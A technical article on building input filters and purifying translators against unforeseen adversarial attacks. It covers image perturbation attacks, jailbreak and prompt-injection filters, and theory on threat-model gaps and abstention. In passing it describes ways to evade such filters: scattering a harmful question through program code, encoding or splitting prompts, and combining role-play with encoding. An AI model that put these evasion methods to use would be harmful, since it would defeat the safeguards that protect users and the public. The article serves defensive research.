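# Choosing training data for input filters and translators that must withstand unknown attacks

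## The defender's problem: training data for attacks nobody has seen

Machine-learning models can fail badly on inputs designed to make them fail. One common protection is to pass inputs through a second model first. An *input filter* reads each input and decides whether to let it through to the protected model. A *translator*, which papers on images mostly call a purifier, rewrites every input, ideally into a harmless version, before passing it on. Engineers train both kinds on examples, which they have to choose before they know which attacks will come.

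The oldest of these attacks is the adversarial example. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) describe it as an input with a small but deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. In their best-known demonstration, the change to each pixel was about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Attacks on language models look quite different because the attacker writes ordinary text. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish two cases by who is attacking whom. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its designer meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, an outsider tries to turn the model against its own user, for instance by hiding instructions in an email that the model reads.

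Image researchers often use four standard attacks. These rely mostly on the gradient, which gives the direction to shift each pixel in order to increase the model's error.

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step in that direction: $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the permitted range after each one; *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack.
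- C&W, which Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for a very small change that produces a label of the attacker's choice.
- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs four attacks in combination, with no settings to tune by hand.

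The "permitted range" comes from a threat model, a statement of what changes an attacker may make. For images, it usually caps either the change to each pixel at $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ limit) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the $\ell_2$ limit). These caps are meant to approximate changes a person would not notice, but Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

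### One filter and one translator

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built a filter for prompts to Anthropic's chatbot Claude to stop jailbreaks that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They fine-tuned a language model to output a verdict on each prompt, which was wrapped in a template describing the classification task. A second classifier checks Claude's answer as it is generated, so the input filter must also catch prompts that would keep the second classifier from recognizing a harmful answer, such as a request to reply in code. In an automated test on chemical weapons, the two classifiers together cut the share of successful jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%.

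Anthropic's researchers have since replaced the input-only filter with one that reads the prompt and then keeps reading the answer alongside it (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). They did this because attackers had found that they could scatter a harmful question through a long piece of program code in fragments that each looked innocent. The researchers needed no new training technique, since the existing input classifier worked well in its new role.

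The translator is DiffPure, introduced by Nie, Guo and colleagues in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first adds random noise to the incoming image, enough to hide the attacker's fine-grained changes but not so much that it erases the object in the photograph. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in the lost detail based on what clean images look like, and the result goes to the classifier. DiffPure doesn't change the classifier, and the diffusion model is trained without any examples of attacks.

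### How researchers keep score

The numbers in this paragraph and the next two are invented. Someone tests a prompt filter on 1,000 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreak attempts. The filter blocks 20 of the harmless prompts, a false positive rate of 2%, and 90 of the jailbreaks. Of the ten jailbreaks it misses, the chatbot refuses four and answers six, so the attack success rate is 6%, not 10%. Attack success rate measures the whole system, so the same filter can look better or worse depending on the chatbot it protects.

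Filters usually output a score, and engineers choose the threshold above which the filter blocks. AUC measures how well the scores separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Say three malicious prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The malicious prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect filter gives 1.

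A translator's accuracy is the share of images that the classifier behind it labels correctly. If that classifier labels 184 of 200 untouched photographs correctly, clean accuracy is 92%. If an attacker then alters the same 200 photographs and the classifier labels 130 correctly, robust accuracy is 65%.

Robust accuracy deserves some suspicion because it is always measured against a particular attack. Croce and Hein define it as the percentage of inputs for which the attack could not find an adversarial example, so a weak attack can inflate it. For example, on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists DiffPure at 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 89.02% clean accuracy. *PurSAMERE* (2026) lists its robust accuracy at 42.2% in a comparison that uses stronger attacks, which average over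 the translator's random noise. The set-ups differ somewhat (clean accuracy is 92.5% in the second), but not by enough to make the 70.64% figure safe to quote.

Even a low false positive rate blocks many harmless prompts when traffic is heavy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are jailbreaks. A filter that catches 90 of the jailbreaks and has a 2% false positive rate would also refuse about 20,000 harmless prompts. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to human attackers would have refused about 44% of Claude's traffic. Their later version, which had a narrower scope, added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, and Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05%.

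### The usual alternative: retraining the protected model

Adversarial training uses no second model. The defender attacks the protected model during training and trains it to classify the attacked inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the weight in the training objective to clean images and half to FGSM versions of the same images, regenerating the attacks as the model changed. On handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The model's average confidence in its remaining errors was still high, at 81.4%.

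Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization represents the attacker, who looks for the change $\delta$ that most raises the loss $L$ on input $x$ with true label $y$. The outer minimization represents the defender, who adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. In practice, the defender uses PGD to search for $\delta$ during training. If the worst-case loss is small everywhere, no permitted attack works, which is a much stronger guarantee than resistance to a list of known attacks. A CIFAR-10 model trained this way reached 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks tried. But the guarantee covers only changes in $S$, the set the defender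 specified in advance.

More recent papers often list the drawbacks of adversarial training. *DBLP* (2025) cites the cost of retraining the entire model, lower clean accuracy and poor results on unseen attacks, and *NADD* (2026) adds the time it takes to generate attacks throughout training. Both papers propose translators, so emphasizing the faults of a rival method strengthens their case. Croce and Hein, who were not proposing a translator, wrote in 2020 that adversarial training was one of the few approaches that nobody had yet defeated. The case for a filter or translator is therefore partly practical, since either can protect a model that its operator cannot retrain or cannot afford to.

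### What goes into a source distribution

The source distribution is the distribution of clean and attacked inputs that the defence learns from. Building one requires several choices that papers often mention only briefly.

The harmless examples in a filter's training data are easy to get wrong. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) describes a filter whose training set gained two new kinds of attack, one written in encodings and one split into pieces that the model has to join up. When the researchers tested the filter on attacks built from templates absent from those additions, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, and the filter caught every attack. However, the training data held no harmless prompts in encoded or split form, and the researchers conclude that the filter had come to associate the form with attacks. It would probably flag a harmless encoded string that a programmer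 pasted in.

Defenses also differ in which attack examples they train on, if any. DiffPure uses none. Lin and colleagues fine-tune a translator only on FGSM examples, which take the least computation to make, and test it on other attacks, including one that bends the image instead of adding to its pixel values. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a middle option for text, a filter built from harmless prompts and openly malicious requests but no real jailbreaks. The method assumes that the defender does not know how an attacker will disguise a request.

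Training a defence also requires the right output for each example. A filter needs a label marking each prompt as harmful or harmless, and the label for a chemistry question depends on what someone decides to count as harmful. A translator can learn from pairs of attacked images and their clean originals, with a penalty for every difference between its output and the original. Lin and colleagues also hold the classifier fixed and penalise the translator whenever the classifier gets the translated image wrong. A translator can also learn from clean images alone, without attacked versions of them.

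The last choice is the proportions of the mix, which researchers sometimes treat casually. Goodfellow and colleagues say that their even split was an initial guess that worked well enough that they saw no need to explore further. The proportions matter more for a filter, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. Sharma and colleagues add pools of harmless queries to the training data to hold down false positives.

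Most of these decisions follow from which of three strategies the defender chooses. The first is to train on known attacks, on the premise, as Nasr and colleagues put it, that a diverse set of attacks will generalise to unseen ones. The second is to train on clean data alone, as DiffPure does, and treat any departure from it as suspect or in need of repair. The third is to write rules and generate examples from them. Sharma and colleagues did this with a "constitution", a plain-English list of forbidden topics (such as acquiring restricted chemicals) and permitted ones (such as explaining the properties of household chemicals). A language model writes prompts for each category, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in jailbreak techniques. Some of those techniques are already known, so this strategy overlaps with the first.

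### Why the usual advice gives no answer

In ordinary machine learning, developers collect training examples like the ones the model will meet. This assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The attacker supplies the test inputs, so they need not resemble the training data. They also need not be independent of one another, because an attacker who finds an input the model gets wrong can send it again.

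Goodfellow's worked example shows how much the repetition matters. Take an image classifier with a 2% error rate and an attacker who may submit 10,000 images. Trying ordinary test images at random, the attacker needs about 50 to hit a mistake, and then submits that image 9,950 more times. The error rate is now 99.51%. In general, with error rate $r$ and $m$ submissions, the rate under this attack is about

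$$\tilde r = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

and it approaches 1 as $m$ grows, for any $r$ above zero. To hold it to 5% over 10,000 submissions, the classifier would need an ordinary error rate of roughly one in 10,000. The arithmetic assumes that failed attempts cost nothing. Goodfellow contrasts a guarded door, where a person who keeps turning up in odd glasses risks arrest, with a detector of fake images, which anyone can probe from anonymous accounts. A public chatbot seems closer to the fake-image detector, though its operator can at least ban accounts.

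Gathering more attacks has limited value because any collection records what worked against earlier models and defences, while attackers adapt to the current defence, as they did with the fragmented questions that got past Anthropic's first filter. Changing the training data changes the filter, which changes the attacks worth trying. The inputs the defence will meet in use (the target distribution) therefore depend partly on the data used to train it (the source distribution), so the defender cannot sample from a fixed population of attacks.

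*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gives the terms the field now uses for the two sides of this mismatch. The source threat model is the one the defender trains against, and the target threat model is the one the attacker follows. An unforeseen attack, a term the paper traces to Kang and colleagues (2019), is loosely a kind of attack that the defender did not use in training. The defender can use the training data to estimate the error under the source threat model, but not under the target.

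## What can be guaranteed when the attack is unknown

Before choosing training data, the defender has to decide what the defence should guarantee. Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, point out that for any fixed classifier someone can construct a distribution of inputs on which it does badly, so any guarantee has to assume something about future inputs. The known guarantees restrict the attacker's changes, let the classifier decline to answer some inputs, or require the target distribution to be a mixture of distributions the classifier was trained on.

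### When the attacker exceeds the source threat model

Dai and colleagues take the first route. In their formulation, a threat model assigns to each input $x$ a set $N(x)$ of inputs that the attacker may put in its place, including $x$ itself. The adversarial risk of a model $f$ is the average worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise:

$$L_N(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x' \in N(x)} \ell(f(x'), y)$$

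Let $S$ be the source threat model and $T$ the target. If $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$ for every input $x$, the target risk can't exceed the source risk, because the defender has prepared for everything the attacker can do. Dai and colleagues use "unforeseen" only for the case where $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$, which is narrower than the usual meaning. For example, if the defender trained on pixel changes of up to 8/255, an attacker who can make changes of up to 12/255, or who can bend the image as well, is unforeseen in this sense.

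The defender can measure only $\hat L_S(f)$, the source risk on the training examples. The target risk $L_T(f)$ differs from it by the sum of two gaps. The *sample gap*, $L_S(f) - \hat L_S(f)$, arises because the training examples are only a sample, and more data shrinks it. The *threat model gap*, $L_T(f) - L_S(f)$, would remain even with unlimited examples of the source attack.

To limit the threat model gap, Dai and colleagues divide the model into a feature extractor $h$, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier $g$, which turns those numbers into an answer. They define the *variation* of $h$ as the average, over inputs, of the largest difference in features that the attacker can produce:

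$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{x_1,x_2 \in N(x)} \lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2) \rVert_2$$

Suppose the loss changes by at most $\rho$ for each unit of change in the classifier's output, and that output changes by at most $\sigma$ for each unit of change in the features. These two numbers are Lipschitz constants. Then

$$L_T(f) - L_S(f) \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The source attacker may leave $x$ unchanged, so the source risk is at least the loss on unchanged inputs. The target attacker can move the features of $x$ only a limited distance, and the two constants limit how much that movement can increase the loss.

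Suppose the target attacker can move the features of three images by at most 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 respectively. The variation is the average of these limits, 0.15. If $\rho = 1$ and $\sigma = 2$, the gap is at most 0.30, so a model with a source risk of 0.20 has a target risk of at most 0.50. If the attacker could move the features by 0.60 on average, the limit on the gap would be 1.20, which is useless for a loss that never exceeds 1. Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be quite loose. The theorem also needs a loss that changes gradually, so it doesn't apply directly to robust accuracy, where each answer is either right or wrong.

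The larger difficulty is that the bound contains $T$, which the defender does not know. Dai and colleagues address this with an *expansion function* $s$. This is an increasing function that approaches zero as its argument does, is never less than its argument, and satisfies $s(V(h,S)) \ge V(h,T)$ for every feature extractor in the class. Given such a function, the gap is at most $\rho\sigma\, s(V(h,S))$, and the defender can reduce $V(h,S)$ without knowing anything about $T$.

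Whether an expansion function exists depends on the attack and on the model. For a linear feature extractor, doubling the permitted size of the change doubles the variation, so $s(v) = 2v$ works. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear $s$ also exists when the target adds changes measured by a different $\ell_p$ distance, provided there is a limit on how much more the extractor stretches some directions than others. If the source threat model allows no changes, however, every extractor has a source variation of zero, whatever its target variation, so in general no expansion function exists. This is the case when a defence is trained only on clean data, so the theorem gives it no guarantee, though it may still work.

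A defender can't measure $V(h,T)$ for an unknown attack, because that requires running the attack, and a defender who could run it would just train on it. Dai and colleagues measured source and target variation for 315 saved versions of 15 image classifiers. In all four pairings of attacks, a straight line with a fairly small slope lay above all the points. This is encouraging for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks, the only kinds they paired, but they say it is unclear whether the linear result holds for neural networks in general.

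### What lower variation bought

Based on this theory, Dai and colleagues propose a change to training called variation regularisation. For each image, they search for the two source attacks whose features differ most, and add a multiple of that difference to the usual adversarial training loss. They tested the models against an attacker who could use whichever of these worked on each image: the source attack, larger pixel changes, a spatial attack that bends the image, or a recolouring attack. The table gives accuracy without and with the extra term for one architecture, ResNet-18.

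| Dataset and source attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, source attack | Robust accuracy, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 88.49% → 85.21% | 66.65% → 67.38% | 0.33% → 11.77% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.83% → 72.91% | 47.47% → 48.84% | 2.48% → 12.59% |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.56% → 78.01% | 49.63% → 50.80% | 25.68% → 31.82% |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but on CIFAR-10 the attacker still succeeds on about seven images in eight. In the second row, the improvement also comes with a ten-point drop in clean accuracy. The gains are uneven as well. The first-row model's accuracy against the spatial attack rose from 0.76% to 34.40%, while the second-row model did slightly worse than before against larger $\ell_2$ changes.

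Another of their experiments bears more directly on the choice of training attacks. It uses a broader source threat model based on LPIPS, a learned measure of how similar two images look. With an LPIPS budget of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 model had 2.1% robust accuracy against a similar set of attacks combined. Doubling the budget raised this to 27.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.6% to 71.6%. Keeping the smaller budget and adding variation regularisation gave 24.9%, with clean accuracy at 85.1%. In this experiment, adding regularisation to training on the weaker attack improved robustness nearly as much as training on the stronger one, with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy.

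All these models were classifiers, so extending the result to translators is an inference. If one treats the translator as the feature extractor and the protected model as the top classifier, the bound would favour a translator that turns every attacked version of a photograph into nearly the same picture. However, $\sigma$ would then describe the protected model, which needs a translator because tiny changes in its input can greatly alter its output. That would make $\sigma$ very large, and the bound would probably be too loose to guarantee anything useful.

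It seems better to count the translator and the protected model together as the feature extractor. Dai and colleagues did something similar in their main experiments, where they took the whole network as $h$ and made $g$ the identity, so $\sigma$ equals 1. A defender following this approach would train the translator to keep the protected model's output stable under the source attacks. The source risk also has to be low, because a translator that turned every photograph into the same grey square would have no variation but a high source risk.

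For a jailbreak prompt, the set $N(x)$ would have to include every text that makes the same forbidden request, and nobody knows how to write that set down.

### Letting the classifier abstain

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) does not use such sets and allows the test inputs to be anything. In one example, a spammer gets explicit images past a detector by laying a large coloured rectangle over them, which no definition limited to imperceptible perturbations would cover.

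A classifier that must answer every input cannot succeed in this setting. Some inputs will be so unlike the training data that the data cannot determine their labels. Closer to the training data, any imperfect classifier still makes some mistakes, and the attacker can find one and repeat it, as in Goodfellow's arithmetic. Abstaining handles the unfamiliar inputs but does not by itself handle the repeated mistake, because that input may look ordinary. The learner can detect the repetition only by examining the unlabelled test inputs together and finding many near-copies.

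Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line, where the true label is positive inside some unknown interval and negative outside it. If the training data includes positive examples, the learner can answer "positive" between the outermost ones and "negative" beyond the nearest negative example on each side. It abstains in the two gaps between these regions, where the ends of the interval must lie, so it makes no errors.

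Now suppose all the training examples are negative, at the whole numbers from 1 to 10. The positive interval could lie in any gap between them. An attacker who knows that it lies between 6 and 7 sends 40 test inputs from there, and two harmless inputs fall in each of the other gaps. A learner that rejects any gap with more than three test inputs, and answers "negative" everywhere else, will reject the 40. It can make at most three errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap and the learner answers only in gaps with three or fewer test inputs. Without the test inputs, it would have no basis for choosing which gap to reject, and rejecting every gap would reject nearly all normal traffic.

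PQ learning turns this into a general goal. $P$ is the source distribution and $Q$ is the target distribution. The learner receives labelled examples from $P$ and unlabelled ones from $Q$, and returns a classifier $h$ together with a set $A$ of inputs that it is willing to answer. For any $P$ and $Q$, and any true labelling $f$ from a known class $C$, the learner must achieve, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

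$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[x \notin A] \;+\; \Pr_{x \sim Q}[x \in A \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) measures errors on the target distribution $Q$ but rejections on the source distribution $P$, because $P$ and $Q$ may differ so much that no learner can guarantee few rejections on $Q$. Without a limit on rejections under $P$, a learner could avoid all errors by rejecting everything.

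### How Rejectron works

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, looks for test inputs on which the training data leaves room for disagreement.

1. Train $h$ on the labelled examples in the ordinary way. Since the true labelling belongs to $C$, some classifier in $C$ fits them perfectly.
2. Search $C$ for a rival classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on as many of the remaining test inputs as possible.
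3. If the rival disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all the test inputs, reject every input on which the two differ, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise stop, and use $h$ to answer everything not yet rejected.

The search in step 2 needs only an ordinary training procedure. The defender labels the remaining test inputs with the opposite of $h$'s answers, adds $n+1$ copies of each of the $n$ training examples with their correct labels, and trains on the result. With that many copies, a mistake on even one training example outweighs mistakes on all the remaining test inputs. Each round rejects more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs, so there are fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ rounds.

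Few errors remain when Rejectron stops. The true labelling is a possible rival, since it agrees with $h$ on all the training data. If $h$ were still answering more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the test inputs wrongly, the search would have found a rival at least as good as the true labelling, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also rejects few clean inputs, because it never rejects a training example, and a rule this constrained that accepts all $n$ training examples is unlikely to reject many fresh ones from the same distribution.

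How many examples this takes depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the class $C$, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. For intervals on a line it is 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron rejects at most a share $\varepsilon^*$ of future clean inputs and makes errors on at most $2\varepsilon^*$ of future target inputs, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}$$

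For intervals, with 100,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon^*$ is about 4.5%. This guarantees at most 4.5% clean rejections and 8.9% errors, even though learning intervals is one of the simplest learning problems. The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of parameters, so the formula can easily give values above 100% for the networks used as filters.

Apart from logarithmic factors, $\varepsilon^*$ shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data. In ordinary learning without noise, error shrinks like $d/n$, so halving it takes about twice as much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no learner can get errors plus rejections below a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs from the target.

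### How many inputs the filter may reject

Although PQ learning does not promise few rejections on the target distribution, it does tie them to how far that distribution has moved:

$$\text{rejections on } Q \;\le\; \text{rejections on } P + \lvert P-Q \rvert_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

The last term is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Suppose a prompt filter's training data is 70% plain questions and 30% questions containing program code. In use, the mix becomes 60% plain questions, 25% questions with code and 15% encoded text, which is new, while the distribution of prompts within each old type stays the same. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, $(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15$. A filter that rejects 2% of prompts from its training distribution may therefore reject up to 2% + 15%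 = 17% of the new traffic.

By the same lemma in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper, rejections of plain questions and questions with code make up at most 2% of all traffic, because these questions are no more common than before. The remaining rejections must be of encoded text. Rejecting that text is correct if it all comes from attackers, but if some comes from programmers who pasted in a harmless string, the theory does not protect them from rejection. When the target shares nothing with the source, the bound allows the filter to reject everything.

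### What the guarantee depends on

The learner chooses the set $A$ after seeing the attacker's inputs, so the theorem holds even if the attacker knows the training data, the classifier and the algorithm. It covers the current batch and, in the PQ version, further inputs from the same target distribution. It does not cover a filter that is trained once and left running while attackers invent new attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running an image detector daily and flagging its rejections for inspection, which makes sense for posts that a platform can take down. A chatbot's answer is harder to take back, so an operator would have to collect unlabelled inputs after deployment and accept that the first users of a new attack may get through.

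The correct label for each input also has to stay the same. Goldwasser and colleagues say that this holds for illegal images in the United States, where legality depends only on the image itself. The assumption is less safe for prompts. If a company decides in March that a kind of chemistry question it used to allow is harmful, the filter's February training labels for those questions are now wrong, and no amount of unlabelled data will reveal this.

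Finally, the class $C$ has to contain the true labelling. If even the best classifier in $C$ may mislabel a share $\eta$ of inputs from both distributions, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 5% for $\eta = 2\%$.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea by training classifiers on 56,000 handwritten lower-case letters. Half of their test set was ordinary images, and the other half was near-copies of eight images that the classifier got wrong, each with one pixel changed very slightly. SelectiveNet, an existing method that learns when to abstain without seeing test inputs, had an error rate of 76.78% on this set, but only 0.81% on a different test that mixed in capital letters. Their own method, a simplified relative of Rejectron, trains a model to tell training images from test images and rejects whatever clearly looks like a test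 image. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors on the test set and rejected few clean letters. The result supports the argument about repeated mistakes, but handwritten letters are very different from prompts.

### Later work on abstention

Researchers have since improved the theory in two ways. One is to stop counting rejections on the source distribution and simply charge a fixed cost $\alpha$ for each input on which the classifier abstains. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, choose where to abstain by considering every classifier consistent with the training data and minimising the worst loss that any of them, if true, would imply. The expected loss is then at most

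$$\alpha\,\lvert P-Q \rvert_{\mathrm{TV}} + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

The bound no longer includes the slow $\sqrt{d/n}$ term. Suppose that 10% of test inputs fall where there is no training data, that the rest follow the source distribution, and that an abstention adds a fifth as much loss as an error. For intervals and 100,000 examples, the expected loss is at most about 0.021, nearly all of it from abstaining on that 10%. Kalai and Kanade note that the learner does almost as well as if it had known both distributions in advance. Their method still needs the unlabelled test inputs and a fixed labelling.

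The other line of work concerns computing time. Rejectron needs a procedure that always finds the best classifier in $C$, and this is believed to be intractable for many classes. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan, 2024) gave the first efficient PQ learners for several basic classes by assuming that the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian. The algorithm repeatedly finds regions where test inputs are far more common than they would be under the training distribution, and removes them. The paper also studied a learner that may refuse an entire test set once it detects a shift. Its version tolerates a moderate shift, while earlier versions could refuse everything over a tiny one.

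*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) refines the removal step by taking the learned classifier's outputs into account when comparing test and training inputs. This makes more classes of functions practical to learn, including logical formulas of the form "these conditions hold, or those do". For a formula with $s$ terms over $k$ yes-or-no features, the running time drops from about $k^{\sqrt{s}}$ to $k^{O(\log^2 s)}$. These advances require training inputs that are, for instance, uniformly random strings of bits, which are very different from photographs and prompts.

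Abstaining has still spread beyond classification. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) cites Rejectron as its main motivation, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies selective prediction to systems that learn by imitation and whose environment may behave differently after training.

Better training data also cannot remove one limit on input filters. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, for some language models, an input filter cannot distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

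### Mixtures of known attacks

A defender who trains on several attack families might hope to be safe against anything that lies between them. Albuquerque and colleagues give this hope a precise form. The *convex hull* of the training distributions is the set of all their mixtures, with weights $\pi_i$ that are never negative and add up to 1. If every distribution shares the same true labelling, the risk on a new distribution $U$ satisfies

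$$R_U \le \sum_i \pi_i R_i + \gamma + \epsilon$$

Here $R_i$ is the risk on training distribution $i$, and the weights are those of the mixture closest to $U$. The term $\gamma$ is the distance from $U$ to that mixture, and $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between any two training distributions. Both distances reflect how well a classifier of a certain type could tell the distributions apart. If $U$ is inside the hull, $\gamma$ is zero. Dai and colleagues cite this work as showing that learning is feasible in that case.

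When an attack is an exact mixture of known families, a filter's miss rate on it is a weighted average of its miss rates on those families, so it can't exceed the highest of them. For example, if a filter misses 3% of role-play jailbreaks, 5% of encoded ones and 12% of those split into pieces, it will miss between 3% and 12% of any mixture of the three. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2021) proves the general version, in which an attacker restricted to mixtures can do no better than use the worst training distribution every time. A defender who believed that attackers would use only such mixtures could therefore concentrate on the worst family.

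There is little reason to believe that an unknown attack will be a mixture of the training distributions. In a mixture of role-play and encoded jailbreaks, some prompts use role-play and others use encoding. If neither training distribution contains prompts that hide an encoded request inside a role-play story, no mixture of them does. An attacker can therefore leave the hull with little invention, by combining two familiar techniques.

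*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) shows that an attacker can gain by combining attacks even without a larger budget. The attacker splits a fixed budget between pixel noise and a small rotation or shift of the image. Against a linear classifier on simple artificial data, this provably works better than choosing the more effective of the two methods for each image. Splitting the budget between two kinds of pixel noise gives no such advantage against a linear classifier. Neural networks trained on real images followed the same pattern. Whether combining attacks helps the attacker therefore depends on the attacks, and it would be risky to assume that combining jailbreak techniques gives as little advantage as combining two kinds of pixel noise.

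Albuquerque and colleagues recommend diverse training data because it makes a new distribution more likely to fall inside the hull. This is sound advice, but adding attack families can make the defence worse at the ones it already handles, and a bigger hull is less useful if the miss rates at its corners go up. Tramèr and Boneh's models trained on several attacks usually made 5 to 10% more errors than models trained on each attack separately. The drop in performance was much larger on handwritten digits, where a model trained on three kinds of pixel noise got only 52% right under attacks that do not rely on gradients. The gradient-based attacks used in training had made that model look more robust than it was. Tramèr and Boneh also prove that, in their artificial setting, no classifier can do better than guessing on average against two particular kinds of noise.

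Rosenfeld and colleagues also looked beyond the hull by allowing slightly negative weights, such as 1.2 times one distribution minus 0.2 times another. They found that doing well on all such combinations is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Even this kind of extrapolation only reweights inputs that the training distributions already contain, so it would never produce the encoded role-play prompt.

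They do object that worst-case analysis is often too pessimistic, since under most real test conditions nobody is trying to defeat the model. But jailbreakers choose their inputs to defeat the filter, so its designer can take little reassurance from this objection. The designer cannot measure $\gamma$ for an attack that doesn't exist yet, but leaving a known attack family out of training gives some idea of how much performance a filter may lose.

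## Training a translator on pairs of attacked and clean inputs

The most direct way to teach a translator to undo attacks is to train it to turn attacked copies of clean inputs back into the originals. The training data also includes pairs with the same clean input on both sides, which teach the model to leave harmless inputs alone. If $T_\phi$ is the translator, $x$ a clean input and $\hat{x}$ an attacked copy, the aim is

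$$T_\phi(\hat{x}) = x \quad \text{and} \quad T_\phi(x) = x$$

for as many training examples as possible. Nobody has to write the correct outputs by hand, since the originals already exist. But the defender has to choose an attack to make the copies and a collection of clean inputs to start from, and the translator may learn to undo only that attack on only that kind of input.

Paired training suits attacks on classifiers, where every attacked input has a clean original. A prompt injection usually has one too, such as the email without the hidden instruction. A jailbreak has no clean original, because the user wanted something forbidden from the start. The closest equivalent is the same request without its disguise. A translator that recovered this request would not produce a harmless output, but it might still be useful, since a chatbot is more likely to refuse a request it can recognise.

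### Pairs from a single text attack

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) trained a text rewriter called ATINTER on examples from one attack, TextFooler. TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms, one at a time, so that "The child is at the beach" becomes "The youngster is at the shore". Each replacement has to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and the attack succeeds when the classifier gives a wrong answer.

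ATINTER also learns from the intermediate steps. If TextFooler replaced "child" first, the sentence would contribute three pairs:

- "The youngster is at the shore" → "The child is at the beach"
- "The youngster is at the beach" → "The child is at the beach"
- "The child is at the beach" → "The child is at the beach"

Gupta and colleagues include the half-finished attacks because each step already lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. A sentence that needs six replacements therefore supplies six attacked pairs, while one that needs a single replacement supplies only one. They don't report results without the half-finished attacks or without the clean pairs, so it is unclear how much either contributes.

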